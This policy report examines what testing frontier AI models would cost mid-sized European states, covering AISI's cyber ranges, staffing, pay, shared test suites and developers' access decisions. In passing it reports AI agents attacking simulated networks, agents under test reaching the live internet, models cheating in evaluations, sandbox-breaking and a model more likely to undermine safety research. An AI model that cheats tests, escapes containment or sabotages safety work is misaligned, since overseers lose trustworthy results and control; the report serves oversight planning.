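All four approaches need people who can test a frontier model or at least judge somebody else's test, and the public money for this seems very small compared with the developers' income. Grimm's comparison of Mistral with Anthropic implies that Anthropic was taking in about $50 billion a year in June. According to AISI, the British institute receives £66 million a year, which is what Anthropic would earn in about fifteen hours at that rate. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. The Dutch government has set aside €120 million for AI, but none of it is for oversight.

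Britain is also pulling further ahead of its neighbours. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%.

The gap is a poor guide to whether a state can afford to test models, though, because testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Processing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two calculations for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses a trillion parameters per token, a long test run of 73 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^20 calculations. Training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations takes as much computation as nearly 70,000 such runs. The developers' wealth matters more when they compete with a ministry for staff or fight a fine in court.

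### What goes into one evaluation

On 1 December, the British institute AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy.

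Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

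If the medians are close to the averages, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total. But *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that these sums cover only model usage. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Ten people at €150,000 a year each would cost €625,000 over five months, about a hundred times the usage bill. The team size is a guess, but even three people would have cost far more than the runs. The institute also had help from a security company, SpecterOps, and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design.

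Designing tasks used to be cheaper. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles, then moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included anyone watching for intruders. Custom ranges can also contain mistakes. In the Zero Energy range, a wrongly configured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside. A small institute should budget for a second attempt too, since even a well-funded one with outside help needs it.

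Testers also need to pay for human comparison groups, because a test score means more to a minister who knows how long a skilled person would need for the same task. In an earlier British evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a tool for taking apart an unfamiliar program in under 11 minutes, for $1.73 of usage, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The institute estimated that a human expert could take about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. At €100 an hour, one expert's attempt would cost €1,200, and ten experts each trying ten such tasks would cost €120,000.

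Measuring how much a model helps an amateur takes even more people, because some have to work with the model and others without it. The institute didn't attempt this with Zero Energy. In biology, such a test may take weeks of supervised laboratory work. A small institute would do better to use results from other countries' comparison groups where they exist, since a Swedish hacker is unlikely to need much more or less time than a British one.

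Usage fees vary widely between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the British institute's costs for a range test of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $2.30 per million tokens, nearly three times the rate for Opus.

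Testers can easily spend too little on compute. The institute has found that raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use changes the measured result, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Failures are especially expensive to interpret. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so a tester who wants to call a model harmless has to fund further attempts after it fails. The institute has released a free tool, optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is stable and continues where the result is still uncertain.

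Containment has become a larger cost since the July incident at the British institute, when agents under test acted on the live internet. According to AISI, the exercise compared two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, those runs would have cost only about $20,000. Afterwards the institute had to change the security of its evaluations, and in October it said some of this work was still unfinished. In another experiment, an agent inside an isolated environment identified the institute and one of its staff. A serious tester therefore needs engineers whose main job is to keep agents contained. AI can help them a little. The institute has used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own platform.

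Analysts must then work out what the agents did. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may show only that the model found a shortcut. Nobody can read 73 million tokens per run, even if much of that is the model rereading its own notes, so analysts use software to find the important passages and then check those themselves. AISI gives away tools for examining the transcripts, along with Inspect, its program for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes already use Inspect.

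Most of the bill is therefore for skilled people's time, with usage fees a small part of it.

### Three uses of compute

A government that tests a model through the developer's interface needs hardly any compute of its own, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The government pays for tokens and for ordinary servers to host the simulated network. It can test the public version of every leading closed model this way.

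Testing an open-weight model takes more hardware, unless the tester rents access from a cloud company. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. Eight advanced AI chips with 140 gigabytes each can barely hold it, and sixteen leave enough spare memory to run it. At an assumed €3 per chip per hour, running sixteen chips for three weeks would cost about €24,000. A tester with its own copy also keeps its questions secret from the developer.

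Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Criminals can run open models without the developer monitoring them, so findings about these models are useful however capable closed models have become by then.

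Research that retrains models or inspects their internal workings needs far more compute. In October the institute published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked, but someone might be able to restore the dangerous ability with further training. Testing such a safeguard on a large model could take a few hundred chips. At the same assumed price, one experiment using 256 chips for two weeks would cost about €260,000, and a research team would want to run many.

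Public supercomputers in the EU could run some of this testing. By late 2025 EuroHPC, a joint undertaking funded by the EU and participating countries, had selected 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with advisers for AI users. The hosts include Sweden, Finland, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands, although several of the machines still had to be built. Ireland, Hungary and Belgium were to have smaller "antennas" that give their users remote access to a partner's machine.

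| Need | What an AI factory offers | Main obstacle for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through a developer's interface | Very little, because the model stays on the developer's machines | A shared supercomputer is a poor place for agents that attack networks |
| Running open-weight models | Suitable chips and technical help | The wait for an allocation may be longer than the time since the last release |
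| Retraining or inspecting models | Large allocations for research projects | Competition from researchers and companies |

A public supervisor can probably get time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, since the regulation behind them counts public-sector applications among their main uses. But no access route seems to be designed for a supervisor. The AI factories give priority to start-ups and smaller companies, and larger allocations go through competitive calls, which suit a planned study much better than an urgent test in the week of a model's launch. Work involving classified information would also be hard to do on a machine shared with companies and universities.

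A national allocation may work better. The EU receives a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid, and the countries that paid the rest decide how to use theirs. A Finnish or Czech ministry could reserve a small part of its national share for a supervisor and give the supervisor priority over other users in an emergency. Running sixteen chips for three weeks uses about 8,000 chip-hours, which is very little for a centre with thousands of chips.

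Experts consulted by the European Commission think Europe's computing infrastructure is not yet large enough to build and run frontier AI models. This shortage hardly affects a supervisor that wants to test a dozen of them a year.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers much more compute than a supervisor would need for testing. The pledge covers research on the safety and security of AI agents and is worth $250 million over five years. The $50 million a year is more than half the British institute's yearly budget, and at €3 per chip-hour it would keep about 1,650 chips running all year. But the pledge is all compute, so it can't pay the engineers who would use the chips, and most of it will go to the wider research community. Nvidia had not yet contracted any of it in mid-October, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*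 (Dina, 2026).

The work is supposed to use Nvidia's software for running agents, which a supervisor may one day have to assess. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory will have similar ties, since OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it up to £200 million in model credits, but it will look for biological threats and won't be judging its donors. Free credits from OpenAI would be a bad bargain for a body that tests OpenAI's models, because a dozen runs on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000.

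### What 3, 15 and 60 million euros would buy

The sums below rest on assumed prices, chosen to be plausible for a well-run public body in western Europe:

- An employee costs €150,000 a year, including taxes, office and equipment.
- A test suite, meaning a set of tests for one subject such as cyberattacks, costs €1 million a year to build and keep current. That pays for four employees (€600,000) and for outside specialists and comparison groups (€400,000).
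- Testing one model on one subject costs €100,000. Half a year of one employee's time accounts for €75,000 of this, and usage for €25,000, enough for about 170 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs.

| Yearly cost, in millions of euros | €3 million | €15 million | €60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff who read disclosures, advise ministers and manage | 0.9 | 3 | 12 |
| Secure computers and buildings | 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
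| Test suites | 1 (one subject) | 5 (five subjects) | 10 (ten subjects) |
| Testing models | 0.8 (eight models) | 5 (ten models) | 15 (fifteen models) |
| Research that retrains or inspects models | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Employees | 14 | 65 | 255 |

A country could cover one subject properly with €3 million a year. Fourteen people could test eight models for weak safeguards in Hungarian, for example, or for the ability to attack control systems in Hungarian power stations. Six of the fourteen would have time to read what others publish. Spending €300,000 on security would be enough to protect a laboratory that tests public products and open-weight models, but not to reassure a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

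A budget of €15 million a year would pay for a recognisable institute. It could test ten models on five subjects and check other countries' results in more detail, but it would have no money for its own research. Britain spends about €1.10 per resident on its institute. At that rate, Czechia would spend about €12 million a year and the Netherlands about €20 million, so €15 million would be roughly in line with British spending for either country. The €120 million that the Dutch government has set aside for AI would fund such an institute for eight years.

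The €60 million institute would have about as many employees as the British one and cost somewhat less per employee, partly because the British also pay for outside research. This similarity modestly supports the assumptions. The institute could spend €9 million on 60 researchers and €6 million on compute, and the compute would be enough for about 23 of the two-week experiments described above. Sweden would have to spend about five times as much per resident as Britain does. A Swedish government might still decide to do it, but it would have to explain why Sweden should duplicate research that the British largely publish.

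These budgets depend far more on salaries than on AI usage fees. If the fees doubled, the smallest institute could still test six models a year instead of eight. If an employee cost €200,000 instead of €150,000, it could test only two, because higher pay also raises the cost of the core staff and the test suite. To save money, a finance ministry should therefore focus more on not hiring people to repeat another institute's work than on reducing usage fees.

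### Five countries with one test suite

Building a test costs the same whether one country uses it or five do, but the cost of running it rises with every model tested. Suppose five countries each want to know how good eight models are at hacking. Excluding core staff, each country working alone would pay €1 million for the test suite, €300,000 for computers and €800,000 for testing the eight models. The table compares this with two ways of sharing.

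| Yearly cost for all five, in millions of euros | Five separate suites | One suite, separate testing | One suite, shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: test suite | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed: computers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fixed: coordination | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per model: testing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10.5 | 6.75 | 2.85 |
| Cost per country | 2.1 | 1.35 | 0.57 |

If the countries share only the test suite, they save about a third but still spend €4 million on testing the same eight models five times. If they also accept each other's results, they save nearly three quarters. One country then tests all eight models, a second repeats two of the tests as a check, and the other three need no laboratory for this subject. Most of the saving therefore depends on the countries trusting each other's results.

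The five could also keep their €3 million institutes and each take a different subject, as in the invented five-country agreement. Together they could test eight models on five subjects, a fifth fewer than the ten models a single €15 million institute could test on the same subjects. But each country would have six people of its own who can read the findings and advise its ministers. That seems worth the reduction in testing, because much of the case for national capacity rests on having such people.

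If five countries use the same test suite, any mistake in it affects all five. If the router in Zero Energy had been misconfigured in a shared range, a second country repeating the test would have got the same flattering score. Somebody outside the team that built the tests has to inspect them, and the coordination budget should pay for that person. A leak would also cost more, because a developer could train a model on the tests and all five countries would have to replace them.

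### How quickly tests go out of date

The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first use. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat an older British range that imitated a small, weakly defended network.

The institute also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a test's tasks are eight times as long as today's best model can manage, that length has to double three times for models to catch up, which takes two years at the older rate and about 14 months at the newer one.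 The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many, so a test's useful life also depends on how much its users are willing to spend.

Updating a test can be cheaper than building a new one. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, but only 39% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. New flaws appear every week, so a small team could keep such a test useful by updating it regularly. A simulated network is harder to update because its designers have to think of better defences.

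The €1 million a year for each suite includes regular updates and, on average, one major rebuild. A suite that needed two rebuilds a year could cost €2 million. The €3 million institute would then be €200,000 over budget before it tested any models, and the €15 million institute would have no money left for testing. If five countries shared a suite and its results, the extra €1 million would come to €200,000 each. Faster progress in AI therefore does more to strengthen the case for sharing than any change in usage fees would.

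Some local tests should stay useful longer, because grid operators replace control equipment far less often than developers replace models. Once a model has broken into a copy of a Portuguese substation's controls, testers can no longer use the test to compare how well two newer models hack, but the grid operator can still use it to check whether its repairs have worked.

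## Whether small public bodies can hire the experts

Most of an evaluation budget goes on salaries, so a government that has secured €3 million a year still has to recruit staff. Developers want the same people and can pay them far more. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023.

### The smallest useful team

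Frontier oversight needs at least four kinds of expert. Evaluation engineers build and run the tests, and work out whether a failure came from the model or the test set-up. Security researchers judge whether an attack that worked on a simulated network would work on a real one. Biologists can tell whether a model's answer would help somebody grow a pathogen or only sounds as if it would. Lawyers who can read technical evidence turn test results into something an enforcer can use, for example by showing that a developer knew about a flaw before release.

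The AI Office recruits a much wider range of specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for applicants, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI hardware, auditing and forecasting. A country of ten million people can leave most of this expertise to Brussels, but it should be wary of having only one person for each skill it keeps.

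If a team has one expert of each of the four kinds, and each has a one-in-five chance of leaving within a year, the team has a 59% chance of losing at least one skill that year. With two experts of each kind, it loses a skill only if both leave, and the chance falls to 15%. Eight experts, a director and someone to run the computers make ten people, which is probably about the smallest team worth setting up. They could read developers' disclosures, run tests that other institutes have published and advise ministers. A team of 14, the size of the €3 million institute, could also build a test of its own.

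*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the EU's AI Office is probably understaffed. It compares the office with METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR has 30 staff who work almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, while the AI Office has to cover many other risks too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit, more than twice the present number.

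METR's size is less discouraging for a small state, because METR invents evaluation methods and a Portuguese team could mostly use existing ones. Total headcounts can also overstate technical capacity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that only about 90 of the British institute's roughly 250 employees were technical staff.

### Pay for engineers and pay for lawyers

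Gardhouse and colleagues converted yearly base salaries at several employers into dollars and compared them. The figures for developers are rough because they rely on employees' reports to salary websites, and they leave out company shares.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
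| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Unknown |
| Developers' European offices | $241,000–422,000, sometimes over $724,000 | About $199,000–290,000 |

The British institute's lowest salary for a senior engineer is higher than the AI Office's highest, but the two pay lawyers about the same. The institute makes a pay exception for the people who are hardest to hire, while the AI Office uses the same pay range for engineers and lawyers.

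A small state could copy the British exception fairly cheaply. Paying the four engineers and security researchers on a ten-person team €50,000 each a year above the normal scale would add €200,000, or about 7% of a €3 million budget. It may be harder to justify to the rest of the ministry why a young engineer earns more than the head of department.

The pay gap between London and Brussels is also smaller after tax. A salary of $175,000 leaves roughly $110,000 after British income tax and national insurance, about the same as the AI Office's highest salary before the light tax EU staff pay. Neither employer pays close to what the developers pay, yet the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. According to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the institute's recruits in its first three months had more than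 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories.

Bitkom thinks that the best candidates care most about the mission, the freedom to move fast and the quality of their colleagues. It therefore wants Germany to hire a technical director with an international reputation first, let that person choose the founding team, and release the money in stages as top people join. It notes that the British prime minister personally helped to recruit the first experts. A Czech or Finnish prime minister could also help with recruitment, but would have less to offer. Many researchers join the British institute partly to work on unreleased models, and developers share those models partly because of who works there. A new institute would have neither the access nor the staff at first. It might do better to look for Czechs and Finns who work abroad and want to come home.

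### Slow hiring in Brussels

Transformer found several problems with hiring at the AI Office in 2025 besides low pay. Hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and it was under pressure to balance their nationalities. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty nine months later. The Office has since filled it.

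The Office attracted some strong people during that time, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. But the July 2026 call suggests the procedure has changed little. It offers about 40 posts over 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants had to register by 8 September and must pass the EU's standard selection tests. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. An engineer with a permanent job in Munich would have to give it up for a one-year contract in Brussels, months after applying.

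None of these rules applies to a national government. A Swedish ministry could shorten its hiring procedure, offer permanent contracts and, where its security rules allow, hire people from outside the EU. The British institute says it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. But a small state gains from this freedom only if its civil service hires faster than the Commission, and many national civil services do not.

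### The German plan for a state-owned company

A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest avoiding this by making the German institute a limited company (GmbH) owned solely by the federal government. Bitkom supports the idea, and so does the think tank Kira, according to the entry *AI Security Institute* (2025) in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

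The German federal company SPRIND, which funds risky inventions, is the model for such an institute. Public-sector pay agreements don't bind a company as they do an authority, but a company funded mainly by the federal government still needs an exemption from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, the ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law lets SPRIND itself decide to pay more when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND may also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute that had to pay for an unexpected round of tests in January.

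Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits come from the special law rather than from the company form, and leave open whether a public authority could get the same freedom. This seems possible, since the British institute is part of a ministry and still pays its engineers more. The German cabinet has also decided to let some non-profit research institutions pay more flexibly, according to the Bundesregierung's *Freedom of Science Act expanded*, so such experts might also work at an existing institution.

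Setting up the institute as a company would not make it independent either, because the government, as the only owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. To protect the institute's right to publish bad news, parliament would have to write it into the law or the company's articles.

Several mid-sized states already have something similar. Finland's VTT and Sweden's RISE are state-owned research companies, and the Netherlands has TNO, a large research organisation with its own statute. A government could place ten people in one of these without founding a new body. But all three also do paid research for industry, so the team would need its own budget and a ban on contracts with AI developers. Dutch law caps pay in public and semi-public bodies at about a minister's salary, which is still well above what the British institute pays.

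### Competition between Brussels and the capitals

Gardhouse and colleagues write that Brussels and the member states make the shortage worse by building up their teams at the same time. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible. If five countries each wanted ten people, they would be looking for 50 while the AI Office tried to fill its 40 posts. Transformer quotes a researcher at the think tank Interface who calls the pool of European AI talent "very small".

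The known staff moves are between Brussels and London. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, and at least one had moved the other way. Two departures are a small share of a staff of about 125, although the count comes from public LinkedIn profiles and would miss some. Nobody has yet documented a similar drain between the AI Office and a mid-sized member state, but most of these states have no such institute, so there has been little chance to see one.

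Some experts would work for their own country but not for the Commission. The Interface researcher says that the most sought-after Europeans who stay in Europe tend to choose cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels. A Dutch institute in Amsterdam might therefore hire people whom the AI Office could not. The Office's contracts are also limited to six years, so people who know how it works will regularly need new jobs. A national government that hires them would benefit from experience they gained on the Commission's payroll. Competition between national bodies and the Office is most harmful at the start, when both need the same few people to lead their teams.

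### Borrowing experts

A small institute may not have enough pathogen testing to employ a biologist full-time, but it could hire one who works there one day a week and keeps a university post. Joint appointments also let researchers keep publishing, which matters to their careers. But in an emergency the institute would need the biologist for a whole week, perhaps in the middle of term, so the contract should give it the right to that time. If the university takes research money from a developer, the biologist should not judge that developer's model.

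Secondments have a similar limit. A cybersecurity agency that lends an engineer to an AI team for a year has one fewer engineer, so the country has no more experts than before. The arrangement works best if the engineer brings back skills the agency needed anyway.

The EU's Scientific Panel offers a larger pool. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires its 60 members to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and they may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider. Most are academics. The University of Cambridge reports that three are researchers at one of its centres, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Each EU country should have one to three nationals on the panel, if suitable candidates applied.

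Article 69 of the AI Act allows member states to call on these experts for their enforcement work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A market surveillance authority explains to the AI Office why it needs help, and the Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the complete request. If it agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the task and two to contribute. The Office can refuse a request as unnecessary or disproportionate, and it must consider how much work the panel can take on.

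The main limit is that requests must concern market surveillance under the AI Act. A Hungarian authority could ask for help with a recruitment tool it suspects of breaking the rules, but a minister could not ask whether a new model threatens the country's banks. The panel would also be short of time if every country used it. Two requests a year from each of the 27 states, with three experts per request, would mean 162 appointments, or nearly three for each expert, on top of their work for the AI Office.

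States may have to pay for the experts' help at the same rate as the Commission, according to the amended text of Article 69 on ai-act-law.eu, but neither the Article nor the regulation gives an amount in euros. At an assumed €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000, little more than one employee costs in a month, so the price is unlikely to deter states.

No member state appears to have used Article 69 yet. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and the work it has described since then is for the AI Office. On 18 November, the panel's leaders and the AI Board discussed how the two bodies could work together, according to Uuk. The European Commission reports that when the experts met on 23 November, they were still deciding what to work on first. Demand may grow once national authorities begin to supervise high-risk systems in December 2027. A mid-sized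 state could submit a small request before then to find out how quickly help arrives.

### What AI tools can take over

AI can already do much of an evaluation engineer's work. The British institute has used frontier models to check its test platform for configuration errors. In one of its evaluations, GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to do a job that could take a human expert about 12 hours. A small team could use such models to write test software, translate prompts into Hungarian, or search thousands of pages of transcripts for signs of cheating.

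AI models are harder to trust with interpreting test results. The British institute found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that takes shortcuts in a test may also take them when analysing test results.

Using AI models as a shortcut could badly mislead a supervisor. If a model summarises 500 pages of a developer's safety report and leaves out the one test that failed, the summary is worse than none, because the minister will think somebody has checked the report. Models can also grade their own output too generously. An institute should therefore be wary of using Claude to grade Claude's output, and should have people check a random sample of any model's grading.

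Much of the work also involves secret information. A team could run an open-weight model on its own computers to read classified files, but the results would be somewhat weaker. Public models often refuse detailed questions about pathogens, so they are least useful to the biologist, who may be the hardest person to replace.

AI tools make a team of ten more productive, but a team of three is still too small. The minimum size depends on how many skills the team needs and whether anyone can take over when an expert leaves. A security researcher with a good model could perhaps cover for an absent engineer for a month. But the institute still needs someone who understands the test well enough to defend its result to a developer's lawyers or a court.

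## Whether developers will let a small state test their models

Even good evaluators can do little without access to the model. Any government can read what developers publish, buy an account or download an open-weight model. But testing a model before release or working inside the company requires privileged access, meaning more access than a paying customer gets. A government needs either the developer's agreement or the Commission's legal powers to get it.

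### What each level of access can establish

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which is a technical report on the model's abilities, safety tests and known weaknesses. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, six researchers at a Norwegian research centre studied the card for these two Anthropic models. They noticed a result that Anthropic had placed beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the British institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research. But they found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings that customers can't use.

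Norway has fewer than six million people, so any mid-sized state could do this kind of reading. It can show that a developer's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is true.

A customer can test how the public product behaves, including whether its safeguards work in Hungarian. Drawing conclusions about the underlying model is much riskier, and a failed attack from a customer's account proves little about it. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms: Fable, which is widely available and has strict safeguards, and Mythos, which has fewer and is only for approved users. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An evaluator who overlooked this would be grading the wrong model. The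 Norwegian researchers also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites security teams to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, which can include Mythos. A national cybersecurity agency could apply, though Anthropic decides who qualifies. Large companies and ministries with an enterprise account can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their own code for flaws without joining the programme. That would help a ministry repair its software, but it wouldn't show how far the model could get in an attack.

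Testers can download an open-weight model, so they can remove its safeguards, retrain it, study its internal workings and repeat a test as often as they like. This lets them draw firm conclusions about what that model can do, but not about other models.

Testing before release gives the developer time to fix what the testers find and the state time to prepare. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an older, weakly defended cyber range run by Britain's AISI in three of ten attempts. AISI could conclude only that the model can exploit poorly protected systems. Privileged access to a model doesn't make up for a test that leaves out strong defences.

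Evaluators who work inside a company can check things that querying its models can't show, such as how well its monitoring catches misbehaviour. METR, the American nonprofit with about 30 staff, did a partial version of this in October for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

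METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader in Prague who had only the published report could not have discovered this.

The review is encouraging for small institutes because a body of 30 people reached its own judgement and published it. Access is a greater concern, because METR saw the withheld examples when Anthropic chose to show them, and a new institute in Lisbon has no comparable record to persuade the company to do the same.

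### Claude Mythos in Europe

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure important software. The first members were 12 American technology companies and about 40 organisations that Anthropic didn't name. POLITICO asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, and it couldn't test the model, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports.

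The Commission was briefed on Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The Next Web reported that the European Central Bank called in euro-area banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software many of them used. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to get ENISA access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. By contrast, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

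Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports, and around the end of May Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) called ENISA the first EU agency to get the model. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. While they were still talking, an American export order stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

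ENISA didn't begin testing Mythos 5 until September, five months after the first announcement. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. OpenAI was much quicker. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. The agency had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

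| Model, 2026 | British institute | ENISA | Agencies of mid-sized EU states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it and published the results within a week | No access in April; offer around the end of May | No known access |
| Mythos 5, June | Tested it; Anthropic's system card includes results | Access from September | No known access |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No access before release | No access in September | No known access |
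| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested it before release | Access about a week after release | No known access |

The last column could be incomplete, because Project Glasswing later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, and a Dutch bank or a Finnish software company may be among them. But a bank can use Mythos to repair its own systems without informing its government, and NATO's participation doesn't give each ally's experts access to the model. The mid-sized states mostly had to rely on what the British published.

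Small states might now learn something from ENISA, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic limits the agency to defensive use. If those terms exclude simulated attacks, ENISA can find out which vulnerabilities Mythos detects in European software but not how well the model would exploit them on its own. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said exactly which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version.

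If the EU needed five months and a trip to California, Portugal would probably not have done better alone.

### Why Britain gets in, and whether others could copy it

The Decoder attributes Britain's access to developers' models to the technical skill of its AI Security Institute. A developer that shares a model gets useful findings back. The institute also benefits from having no regulatory power. It continues to build relationships with developers, and most recently announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

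Despite its skill, the British institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September, although comparable American organisations did, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

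Anthropic gave no reason for its refusal. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks this is only the beginning. He argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so it has little reason to like a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models. The British government replied, fairly, that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports. The institute has since also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. One company's refusal doesn't establish a policy, but it does show that a government with no legal right to a model can lose access overnight, however good its testers are.

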